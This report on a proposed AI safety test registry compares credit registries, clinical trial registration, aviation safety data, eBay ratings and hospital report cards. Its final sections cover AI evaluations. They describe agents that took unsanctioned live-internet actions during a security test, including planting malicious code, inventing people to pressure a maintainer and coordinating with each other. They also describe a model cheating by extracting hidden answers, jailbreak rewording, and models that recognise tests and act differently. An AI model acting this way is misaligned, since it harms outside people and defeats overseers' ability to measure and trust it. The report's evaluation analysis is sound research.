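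Grant describes two such studies. Barron and Staten (2003) hid the positive information in American credit files to imitate Australia's more limited records. Turner and colleagues (2012) worked at the Policy and Economic Research Council (PERC), an American research group that has long argued for fuller credit files. Using Australian bureau data from 2008 and 2009, they found that one proposed version of the reform would lower default rates and let lenders accept more applicants, but Australia adopted a different version.

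Simulations of this kind can only find a selection effect. The ten defaulters in the example default whatever the registry contains, because their repayments are already in the data. Borrowers in the simulation cannot decide to pay on time to protect a good record, or use a better score to borrow too much. The result also depends on the assumption that lenders will follow the score. Such a simulation is therefore not evidence that positive records make borrowers behave better. A simulated safety registry that sorted existing models by their known test results would likewise not show that the registry changed developers' behaviour.

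### Consent in Brazil and a new register in Finland

Brazil first required a consumer's consent before a credit bureau could open a repayment record, and later switched to automatic inclusion. Under the consent rule, a missing record might only mean that the person had never signed up. A safety registry that developers could choose to join would have the same problem.

Briglevics and colleagues review evidence from Brazil, where a different change altered the threshold for reporting loans to the country's credit registry. Afterwards, risky firms borrowed more, mostly from banks they hadn't used before, while safer firms got lower interest rates, mostly from their existing banks. Firms could therefore benefit from a fuller record without switching lenders, because their own bank had to offer better terms once rival banks could see that record. These results concern the terms and availability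 of loans, so they are evidence about lenders' choices and competition rather than firms' conduct.

Finland opened its positive credit register in 2024 to show lenders more of what applicants already owe. The register is too new for researchers to measure defaults over six years, as they did in Hungary. They will also face the same difficulty in detecting an effect on borrowers' conduct, because people who borrowed shortly before the register opened have been repaying under it too.

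### New registries in Bosnia and the United Arab Emirates

A country that creates its first credit registry starts recording defaults and repayments at the same time. Its experience can show how lenders react when they suddenly learn much more about borrowers, but not what the repayment records contribute on their own.

Bosnia and Herzegovina introduced a registry in July 2009. Lenders had to report every loan they made and whether the borrower repaid it, fell behind or defaulted. Bos, De Haas and Millone studied one small-business lender that had kept all its applications from before and after the change, with the reasons for each rejection. They compared areas with many competing lenders to areas with few, which is closer to having a comparison group than anything available for Hungary.

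According to VoxEU, the lender's rejection rate rose from 8% to 15%. Loan officers relied more on the registry, especially its information on existing debts, and less on softer grounds such as a bad recommendation. Average loan size fell by 19%, and first-time borrowers got shorter and more expensive loans that required more collateral. The present value of the lender's total lending fell by 49.7% in a year, a large loss of access to credit for applicants, at least at first.

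Repayment improved. In areas with strong competition, the share of loans to new borrowers that survived their first 12 months rose from 92.5% to 97.5%. The lender's profit on each dollar lent, measured as net present value, rose from 11 to 14 cents.

Better selection alone is unlikely to explain the drop in defaults. As a rough check, suppose the overall rejection rates applied to new borrowers in those areas. Out of 100 applicants, the lender used to accept 92, and about seven of them defaulted within a year. Afterwards it accepted 85, and about two defaulted. For selection alone to explain the drop, about five of the seven extra people it refused would have had to be future defaulters, and very few lenders can pick out bad borrowers that accurately. Smaller loans, which are easier to repay, probably explain part of the drop. Borrowers may also have become more careful, and some risky people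 may have stopped applying. The figures don't separate these explanations, so Bosnia offers good evidence of tighter lending but only weak evidence of a conduct effect.

Good customers eventually benefited, but not at first. *Information Sharing in a Competitive Microcredit Market* (De Haas, Millone and Bos, 2021) found that the lender also applied the stricter terms to customers it already had before the registry existed. VoxEU reports that repeat borrowers then received progressively larger, longer and cheaper loans, mainly where competitors could lure them away.

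That delay could be a problem in AI. A borrower in Bosnia could build a record over several loans, but a frontier model may be on the market for only a few months before its successor replaces it. This is another reason to file results by developer as well as by model.

The evidence from the United Arab Emirates is similar but thinner. VoxEU reports, anecdotally by its own description, that loan approvals fell sharply after a new registry was introduced there in 2014, although people had widely expected it to make banks more willing to lend. At most, this supports the idea that lenders become cautious when they first see everyone's debts. It doesn't show a selection effect or a conduct effect.

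By contrast, Jappelli and Pagano (2002) and a study of 129 countries by Djankov and colleagues (2007) found more lending in countries with more information sharing. Jappelli and Pagano also linked information sharing to lower credit risk. VoxEU's explanation is that a registry reduces lending at first and increases it later, when lenders have become more profitable. That may be right, but countries with good registries also tend to have good courts and stable banks, and a comparison between countries can't easily separate the effects of these from the effect of the registry.

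### What happens when negative records disappear

Sweden and Chile provide a test in reverse, because some people there lost their negative records earlier than they could have expected.

In Sweden, a rule change removed some people's records of missed payments sooner than others'. Bos, Breza and Liberman (2018) found that people whose records lasted longer borrowed less and were less likely to have a job. A negative record can therefore do harm beyond the credit market. The study doesn't address whether the prospect of that harm had made anyone more careful beforehand.

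In 2012 Chile made credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of a large part of the adult population. Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018) found that total borrowing fell. People whose defaults had disappeared borrowed more, but some people who had never defaulted borrowed less because lenders could no longer tell the two groups apart. Those who suffered most were poor borrowers with short credit histories, who had little except the absence of a default to show lenders.

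The Chilean evidence suggests that a failure-only registry is better than none for subjects who have avoided failure, provided readers know that they have been tested. Chile's non-defaulters were in a better position than an AI developer with a blank record, since many of them had borrowed and repaid.

People seem to value a clean record highly. Grant cites Liberman (2016), which used another natural experiment in Chile and found that borrowers would have paid 11% of their monthly income for a good credit reputation. This is the most direct hint in the evidence from these countries that records affect conduct, because people who would pay that much for a good record should also be willing to make some effort to keep one. It is only a hint because the study measured how much borrowers value a good record, not what they do to protect it.

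A negative record can change behaviour even when its readers already know what it contains. Briglevics and colleagues describe research by Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2011) on a reform that forced lenders to share their bad opinions of firms. Lenders that already held a bad opinion of a firm cut their lending to it anyway, because they expected other lenders to react. Similarly, a business customer that has privately noticed a flaw in an AI model might keep using it until the failure appears in a registry, then leave before other customers do. A listed failure would then harm the developer more than the information in it seems to justify, especially if the developer is small and depends on a few customers.

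### Contributors with the opposite incentive

Lenders share records of default more readily than records of repayment, partly because they compete for customers. According to Briglevics and colleagues, private lenders may never agree to share positive data, because a rival that can see who a bank's best customers are will try to take them. This is partly why governments stepped in. In Hungary, lenders had to report their good customers, and customers could not keep a large debt out of the registry.

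AI developers that report their own test results would much rather enter passes than failures. They would therefore have little reason to resist a law that added passes to a safety registry, whereas the law that added repayments to credit registries had to overcome the banks' resistance. The harder task for AI registries is getting a complete list of failures from someone who gains nothing by hiding them, which credit registries did before they added repayments.

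## Clinical trial registries, flight data and marketplace ratings

Medical researchers have spent decades trying to stop unfavourable results from going unpublished. Journals prefer trials in which a treatment worked, and a drug company has little reason to publicise one in which its drug failed. A doctor who read every published trial of a drug could therefore think it much better than it is. A safety registry that relied on AI developers to enter their own results would probably have the same bias towards favourable results, which is the opposite of the bias in credit registries.

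### Registering a trial before it starts

The main remedy in medicine is to make researchers register a trial publicly before they run it. The entry gives the trial's purpose and design, who can take part, and the *primary outcome*, the measure that will decide whether the treatment worked. That measure might be the number of heart attacks over five years. A 1997 law created the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, and a few years later many major journals stopped accepting trials that researchers hadn't registered in advance.

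If a company registers ten trials and publishes the results of four, anyone can check the registry and see that six are missing. Registration also makes it harder for researchers to measure twenty things and present the most flattering one as the point of the trial. In the earlier example, an AI developer ran a safety test five times in private and published one pass. If it had registered each run beforehand, readers would have seen that the other four results were missing.

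Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease from before and after registration became normal. All were funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government body. Researchers found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%), but in only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%). None of the older trials had been registered before publication, while all of the newer ones had.

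Kaplan and Irvin suspect that the earlier researchers had more freedom to choose their main outcome after seeing the data. In 12 of the 25 registered trials, the treatment significantly improved some other heart-related measure. If the researchers could have called that the main result, about half of the newer trials could have reported success, close to the earlier 57%. Unpublished trials are a less likely explanation, because researchers publish nearly all of the institute's large trials.

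Registration probably explains part of the drop, but the study can't show how much. Registration began at the same time for every trial, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the newer trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't establish a cause.

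The trials also changed in what they measured, but that can't be the main explanation for the drop in the share that found a benefit. By a count from Kaplan and Irvin's list, 16 of the 30 older trials measured something indirect, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 newer ones. Lowering blood pressure is often easier than preventing deaths. But the drop is nearly as large among trials that counted deaths or illness, where 7 of 14 older trials found a benefit and only 1 of 21 newer ones did.

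Nor can papers that never named a primary outcome account for it. There were seven of these among the older trials. Even if all seven had reported a conveniently chosen success, that would leave 10 successes among the other 23, or 43%. (Researchers could still have picked an outcome late and then called it primary in the paper, which nobody could check without a registry.)

A success rate of 8% is also low for very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covered 120 of them and found that 33 (28%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. The institute may simply have chosen hard questions after 2000 or had bad luck.

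If Kaplan and Irvin are right, registration changed what researchers could claim. It did not change the drugs themselves. Likewise, if an AI registry required developers to register tests in advance, the share of passes might fall at first even though the models were as safe as before. This would be progress, since each pass would mean more, but it would be neither a selection effect nor a conduct effect in the sense of safer models. Those effects would have to come later, from people who used the more reliable record.

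### Getting the results posted

Registration shows that a trial's result is missing, but someone still has to obtain it. US law requires the sponsor of certain trials (the organisation that starts and controls the trial) to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. Congress passed the law in 2007, but a rule clarifying which trials it covered took effect only a decade later.

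DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, concluded that compliance was poor and not improving. They downloaded the entire registry and found 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of these trials (40.9%), and either on time or late for 2,686 (63.8%). The other 1,523 had no posted results.

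The deadline did have some effect, as submissions rose steeply when it approached. The median result arrived after 424 days, 59 days late. An earlier study had found only 13% of trials reporting within a year, but the difference shouldn't be attributed to the new rule. DeVito and colleagues point out that the earlier researchers couldn't tell exactly which trials the law covered and included some that it didn't.

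Companies had about three times the odds of posting on time that universities and hospitals had, after adjustment for other differences. The sponsors with the most trials had almost 12 times the odds of those with the fewest. Trials sponsored by the American government had the worst record, with 31.4% posted on time. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) examined 7,274 trials that were due to report under a similar European Union rule. Only about half had done so, and companies and frequent sponsors again did better.

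This is mildly encouraging for AI, because frontier developers are large companies with staff who can handle paperwork. But once an American trial was overdue, it was more likely to stay unreported if a company sponsored it. Perhaps companies post results routinely, so the few trials they miss include the ones they would rather not discuss. This is a guess, because DeVito and colleagues didn't examine what the missing trials had found.

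The weakness was enforcement. Regulators could fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each late trial, or over $3.6 million for a trial a year late, but DeVito and colleagues found no sign that they had ever done so. The Food and Drug Administration, the regulator in charge, sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021. In the meantime, DeVito and colleagues built a public website that names each sponsor and its overdue trials, in the hope that embarrassment would help bring sponsors into compliance.

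The 1,523 missing trials could be listed only because they had been registered. Nobody could make a similar list of AI safety tests today, since no one knows which tests developers have planned or run. Even a badly enforced registry would be an improvement.

But advance registration would be easier to evade in AI than in medicine. A drug trial needs patients, doctors and an ethics committee's approval, so it is hard to run in secret. A developer can run many safety tests on its own computers in an afternoon, see that the model passes, and only then register a test as if it were still planned. Advance registration therefore suits tests that the developer can't rehearse, for example because an outside evaluator keeps the questions secret. For other tests, somebody would need access to the developer's internal logs to check that it hadn't run the test before registering it.

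### Recording every flight

Airlines have done more to collect records of things that went right. The older American system is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has taken confidential reports since 1976. A pilot might report that she lined up with the wrong runway and noticed just in time. NASA removes the names and makes the reports public.

ASRS has the same gap as the AI incident databases, because people report only when something has gone wrong. If reports of wrong-runway approaches double, pilots may be making more mistakes, there may be more flights, or a pilots' magazine may have urged its readers to report. NASA warns users of the data not to treat the number of reports as a measure of how often something happens.

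Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) uses data that aircraft record on routine flights, such as speed, height and rate of descent, so it doesn't depend on people submitting reports. The airline copies the data, and software flags the flights that went outside set limits. The data also include the uneventful flights.

Suppose one airport had 40 landings that were too fast out of 20,000, and another had 10 out of 1,000. The second airport had fewer fast landings but has the bigger problem, because its rate is 1% rather than 0.2%. An airline can then look for a cause, such as an arrival route that leaves pilots too high, and check whether the rate falls after the route changes. It could not compare these rates using reports alone.

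Since 2007 another programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), has pooled these flight data with voluntary reports and other records from many airlines. An airline that sees a particular warning only twice a year may dismiss it, but if forty airlines each see it twice a year at the same airport, the pooled records reveal a hazard.

### Why airlines and pilots take part

Pilots had good reason to fear a machine that recorded their mistakes, so the programmes had to offer protection:

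- A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to ASRS within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA has no power to punish anyone, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does, has promised not to use the reports for that purpose except in cases of accidents and crimes.
- The FAA has a similar rule for FOQA data, with an exception for criminal or deliberate acts. At many airlines, only a "gatekeeper" whom the pilots' union accepts can find out who was flying.
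- In ASIAS, a non-profit company called MITRE holds the data. An airline can compare itself with the pooled figures, but it can't look up a named rival.

These protections remove most of the mechanisms discussed so far. Passengers can't use ASIAS to choose a safer airline, so there is no selection effect through customers. An airline doesn't lose business over a bad entry either, so Padilla and Pagano's disciplinary effect doesn't apply. The main remaining mechanism is learning, where an airline finds and fixes a problem it didn't know it had. Pilots may also fly more carefully because they know software will flag a bad landing.

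No known study has measured either of these effects by comparing similar airlines with and without the programmes. Fatal airline accidents became much rarer in the United States while FOQA spread, but cockpit warning systems and training improved in the same years. Airlines also joined voluntarily, and the early joiners may well have been the more careful ones. The claim that flight data changed conduct is plausible and widely believed in the industry, but the evidence for it consists mainly of examples.

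Good safety data can fail to prompt any change. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. That March, the National Transportation Safety Board reported on the 944,179 commercial flights in and out of the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. It counted 15,214 occasions on which an airliner and a helicopter had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The data needed to calculate the rate of close encounters existed before the crash, but the helicopter route stayed open until afterwards.

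AI developers could copy the automatic recording of flight data fairly easily. If the software that runs safety tests logged every run, nobody would have to decide which results to enter. Anonymity would be harder to copy, because dozens of airlines contribute to ASIAS, while a pool of results from five or six frontier developers would lead people to guess who had failed which tests. Anonymity would also defeat the purpose of a registry meant for customers or insurers. Developers might accept a confidential pool of every test run more readily than a public one, but then only other developers and perhaps a regulator could put pressure on them.

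### What silence means on eBay

Online marketplaces identify the sellers they rate, and a good record is worth money to a seller. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) had an established dealer sell matched batches of old postcards, some under his usual name and some under new identities. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more for postcards sold under his usual name.

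Nearly every seller on eBay has an excellent record. In a sample of sellers from 2007, the average share of positive ratings was 99.09%. These ratings overstated buyers' satisfaction, because many disappointed buyers left no feedback. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) notes this, citing earlier work by Nosko and Tadelis.

Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, used missing ratings as evidence of seller quality. They divided a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales, including those that nobody rated. Suppose two sellers each have 100 sales and no negative ratings, but one has 80 positive ratings and the other has 40. The usual score is 100% for both. The new measure gives 80% and 40%, and the second seller probably has many unhappy customers who left no rating.

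They then tested the measure in an experiment on eBay's search results. The site showed randomly chosen buyers more listings from sellers who scored well, and those buyers were more likely to come back and buy again. Sellers couldn't see the new score and so had no reason to behave differently, which means this was a selection effect.

eBay could calculate the score because it knew how many sales each seller had made. A safety registry that counted only published results couldn't do the same. With advance registration, though, readers could divide a developer's passes by all the tests it had registered, and a developer with 40 passes from 100 registered tests would look much worse than one with 80. Silence would then count against a developer without anybody having to prove that it had hidden a failure.

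### When eBay made it safe to complain

Buyers stayed silent partly because they feared retaliation from sellers, who could also rate them and used this to punish complaints. *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* (Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, 2018) found that when the buyer rated first, sellers answered a negative or neutral rating with one of their own 37% of the time, compared with 0.04% of the time after a positive rating. In May 2008, eBay limited sellers to positive ratings, so buyers could complain without getting a bad rating in return.

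Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, followed about 15,000 eBay users from before the 2008 change until summer 2009. They measured sellers' behaviour with a separate set of star ratings that eBay had introduced a year before the change. Buyers rated the description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges, and eBay published only averages, so a seller couldn't tell who had given a low mark. The rules for these ratings didn't change in 2008.

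The average star rating rose from 4.706 to 4.764. Scores were so bunched together that this increase took a seller from roughly the 40th percentile to the 60th. Sellers with below-median scores improved by 0.090 stars, and those above the median by 0.032. Klein and colleagues found no significant increase in the number of sellers who left the site, so they concluded that the improvement came from sellers who stayed and behaved better, which is a conduct effect in the terms used here.

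Hui and colleagues studied the same change using every transaction in eBay's Electronics category over two years, and came to a different conclusion. Negative ratings fell by half, low star ratings by 19% and disputes by 17%. They attributed 49% to 77% of the improvement to selection, as bad sellers left or sold less, and the rest to better conduct.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as selection. Suppose a good seller and a bad one each make 100 sales, and 2% of the good seller's sales and 10% of the bad seller's go wrong, for a total of 12 bad sales. After the change, the good seller makes 150 sales with 1% going wrong, and the bad one makes 50 with 8% going wrong, for a total of 5.5. The shift in sales alone would have cut bad sales from 12 to 8, and better service accounts for the further drop to 5.5. By this measure, selection accounts for 62% of the improvement. But neither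 seller has left, so someone who counts only exits would find no selection.

Hui and colleagues seem to be right on this point. They also object that Klein and colleagues began tracking sellers a year before the change, so the sample over-represented experienced sellers who were unlikely to leave. When Hui and colleagues applied their own method to that sample, their estimate for selection was still 48% to 58%. Klein and colleagues' test for exits also wasn't very sensitive. About 1.2% of sellers left each month before the change, and the margin of error in the main estimate allows for a rise of about a third in that rate.

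However, the 49% to 77% estimate for selection comes from what Hui and colleagues call a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It assumes that without the change, each seller would have kept selling the same amount at the same quality, but allowing for trends changed the result little. Even at the highest estimate, nearly a quarter of the improvement came from better conduct. Together, the two studies are good evidence that sellers behave better when a shared record becomes more honest, but weaker evidence of how much better.

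The sellers could also improve easily. In a sample of 470 negative comments from before the change, 43% were about poor communication and 11.5% about slow shipping. Answering an email takes a seller little effort, whereas making a frontier model reliably refuse dangerous requests might take a developer months. Developers would therefore probably respond more slowly than the sellers did.

The eBay case may be more useful for understanding contributors. An outside evaluator that wants to test a company's next model is rather like a buyer under eBay's old system, because the company can retaliate for a bad report by refusing access next time. OpenAI's control over what outside testers may publish suggests that the problem is real. A registry could help by giving evaluators a right of access that doesn't depend on their earlier findings. Averaging results to hide their source, as eBay did with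 its star ratings, wouldn't work with three or four evaluators.

### Hospitals that chose easier patients

Those being rated can also improve their records without improving anything else. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing "report cards" on how many patients died after heart bypass surgery. *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that supporters expected patients to find better hospitals and hospitals to raise their standards, while sceptics worried that surgeons would turn away the sickest patients.

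In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tested this with national records from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. They looked at all patients at risk of needing heart surgery, whether or not they had it. A study of surgical patients alone would have missed anyone the surgeons turned away.

Both sides were partly right. Patients were better matched to hospitals, but hospitals also did fewer bypass operations on severely ill people and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards didn't cover. Dranove and colleagues found that, on balance, hospitals used more resources and patients had worse outcomes, especially the sicker ones. They concluded that the report cards did harm, at least in the short run.

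A hospital can improve its record by refusing very ill patients, even if more patients die as a result. In a hypothetical example, a hospital has 800 patients in fairly good condition, 1% of whom die after surgery, and 200 very ill patients, 10% of whom die after surgery and 15% without it. If it operates on everyone, 28 of the 1,000 die, and the death rate on its report card is 2.8%. If it turns away the 200 very ill patients, 8 of its 800 surgical patients die, and the rate on its report card is 1%. But 30 of the patients it refused also die, so total deaths rise from 28 to 38.

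The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but the adjustment can only use what is in the records. A surgeon who has examined a patient knows more, and so still has a reason to avoid the riskiest patients in each category.

An AI developer could do something similar by choosing tests that its model is likely to pass. It might run a full set of tests on offensive language, where recent models do almost perfectly, skip the ones on biological weapons, and end up with a long list of passes on its record. A developer might also put its effort into the tests that the registry lists and neglect other dangers, just as hospitals moved patients to treatments that the report cards didn't cover.

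One limit of the comparison with surgeons favours AI, because a registry can require every developer to take the same test, while no authority can send every surgeon the same patients. A common test would remove the easiest form of selection, choosing which tests to take, at least for the dangers that somebody has thought to test. Also, a patient whom a surgeon refuses is directly worse off, whereas skipping a safety test does harm only if the test would have found a hazard that the developer could have fixed.

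Other differences make the AI case worse. A developer builds the model it submits and can adjust it to suit the test, whereas surgeons don't create their patients. It is also much easier for a developer to dispute that a model failed than for a surgeon to dispute that a patient died.

### What each system required

| System | What it required | Who checked | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial registries | An entry before the trial and, for many trials, results within a year | Journals checked for registration; regulators could fine sponsors for missing results but rarely acted | Fewer large heart trials claimed success, perhaps partly because of registration; many sponsors still missed the deadline |
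| ASRS | Nothing; reports are voluntary | NASA screens reports but can't tell what people left out | Pilots report mistakes; no known measure of safer flying |
| FOQA and ASIAS | Nothing by law, but airlines that join record routine flights automatically | Airlines, with MITRE analysing the pooled data | Airlines can find and track hazards; no known study isolates the effect on conduct |
| eBay after May 2008 | No duty to rate, but sellers could no longer punish buyers for complaining | Buyers, with eBay holding the sales records | Sellers gave better service, and worse sellers lost sales |
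| Bypass report cards | Publication of death rates after surgery | State governments | Hospitals avoided some very ill patients; matching of patients to hospitals improved |

Of these examples, only the eBay change has good evidence that those being reported on treated people better. The ratings came from customers, who knew when a parcel hadn't arrived. An AI company's customers rarely notice a model's hidden dangers, so someone else would have to check for them, and would need information that the developer didn't select.

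Researchers could tell that surgeons were turning patients away because Medicare had records of those patients. eBay's own sales records likewise showed how many buyers had left no feedback. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a complete log of test runs, held or inspected by someone other than the developer. Without one, a registry's readers would see the favourable results and have no way to find the failures left out.

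## How much a passed safety test proves

A passed safety test is only a sign that a model won't cause harm once people use it, which is what registry users care about. A repaid loan is itself the outcome the lender wanted, so readers who treated a passed test the same way would be misled even by a complete log of test runs.

A failed test also proves more than a passed one. If a model gives a tester workable instructions for a weapon, it can give them to somebody else, and later refusals don't change that. If it refuses, the tester has learned only that it refuses that request, worded that way, with those safeguards in place. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% when the same requests were rewritten using known tricks for getting round safeguards.

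A failure can be a false alarm, for instance if an automated judge marks a harmless answer as dangerous, but anyone with access to the answer can check that by reading it. A pass is harder to check, because ten refusals don't show how the model would have answered an eleventh request.

### Weak tests and broken tests

A model passes a test of dangerous abilities when it does not complete the task. The model may lack the ability, or the tester may not have tried hard enough to bring it out. Evaluators call efforts to bring out an ability *elicitation*, which includes writing better prompts, training the model further on similar tasks, breaking its safeguards and giving it software tools.

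The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since 2023. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before February 2025, AISI wrote that its testers had a long way to go before they could claim to get as much out of a model as a motivated attacker would. It also considered the science too new for any test to certify that a system was safe. Evaluators still have similar doubts. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it was very difficult to make sure that results mean much outside the test settings.

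Time is one limit on elicitation. NPR reported that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit. AEF-1, a disclosure standard that several evaluators have adopted, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. If a registry listed only verdicts, a pass after four days would look the same as a pass after 20.

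A broken test can also produce a pass. If a software tool crashes, the model can't finish the dangerous task, and a careless scorer may conclude that it lacks the ability. AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* therefore requires evidence that a person or a frontier model can complete at least one sample of the test. Test designers must also run the test on a frontier model and check the logs by hand for faults that could lower a model's performance.

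### How many clean runs are enough

AI models can respond differently each time, so one clean run is weak evidence even when the test is good. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share f of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − f)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of f at which that chance falls to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs, with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible |
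|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a model passes every run of a test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is close to 3 divided by the number of runs, once there are more than about 30. Much safety testing uses far fewer runs. AISI noted that human experts who probe a model by working through planned scenarios usually test each scenario only once. A single pass rules out only very high failure rates for that scenario.

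Even 300 clean runs may not be enough for a popular model. A failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million similar requests.

### Ten bad runs out of 122

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models acting as agents. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, disclosed that in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

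AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The public doesn't get the models in that form, so the results don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

The behaviour appeared in 10 of 122 runs, a rate of 8.2%. At that rate, an honest evaluator who stopped after ten runs would have had a 42.5% chance of seeing nothing wrong, since (112/122)¹⁰ = 0.425, and could have recorded a pass. The evaluator would have needed about 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

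This calculation pools different models and assumes that the runs were independent. The models clearly differed:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | Chance that ten runs would all be clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 75% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | – |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 42.5% |

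The five models with no bad runs had only about nine runs each on average. Nine clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, which is higher than Mythos 5's observed rate. A registry that listed all five as passes, without the number of runs, would make the apparent safety gap between them and Mythos 5 seem far more certain than it is.

The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts and files. AISI found that later agents used them. So some of the ten bad runs probably wouldn't have happened without an earlier one.

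Clean runs can also mislead when they aren't independent. Suppose a test has many versions, and one in ten always provokes the behaviour while the rest never do. If an evaluator picks a version at random for each of ten runs, there is a 35% chance that all ten are clean. If the evaluator picks one version at random and runs it ten times, the chance is 90%, because the last nine runs only repeat the first. For the formula to apply, the evaluator has to vary the task as well as repeat it.

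AISI discovered the behaviour when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation live. The challenge was meant to measure hacking ability, and a scorer who checked only whether each agent had solved it would have missed the attack on the software project. AISI is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed. A pass is evidence only about the behaviour that somebody looked for, so a registry should let contributors correct old entries after rechecking their tests.

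### How scoring rules change a result

Two evaluators can watch the same runs and still reach different verdicts. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it counted such attempts:

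| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Estimate is outside the range that METR's tasks measure reliably |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

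Suppose a registry set its danger threshold at 48 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under METR's usual rule, with even the top of the interval below the threshold, but it would fail under both of the other rules. The usual rule is sensible for measuring honest ability, but in a safety registry it makes a model that cheats look less capable and therefore safer, so the registry needs to list the cheating rate separately.

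The result also depends on how repeated attempts are combined. If a model completes a dangerous task on 10% of attempts and the evaluator allows ten, the average score is 10%, the chance of at least one success is 65%, and the chance of succeeding on most of the attempts is practically zero. The 65% figure is the one to use when the concern is an attacker who can keep trying, while the average is better for estimating what happens in typical use.

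In November 2026, Business Standard reported on an Anthropic paper which argued that tests of single replies can miss dangers that develop gradually over a conversation, such as when a user slowly steers a model into helping with a romance scam. Under Anthropic's approach, a model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point in the conversation. If each reply had an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate, a model would fail 2% of single-reply tests but 33% of conversations with 20 replies.

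### When a model recognises the test

Repeating a safety test won't show how a model behaves outside tests if it behaves differently when it recognises one. This is probably the hardest problem for any registry that lists passes.

Frontier models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 records of model interactions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record from real use, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three closed families. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, because a model may notice more when asked outright than it would unprompted.

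Models also recognise tests without being asked. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic research that looked for signs of this recognition in a model's internal activity. The signs appeared in about 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. In one alignment test of Claude Opus 4.7, about 9% of transcripts contained a remark from the model that it might be in a test. These figures come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that it didn't recognise the test.

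The evidence is less clear on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent testing group, saw more covert misbehaviour when they suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, and less when they inserted such reasoning. Their training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that part of the improvement may therefore have come from models noticing the test.

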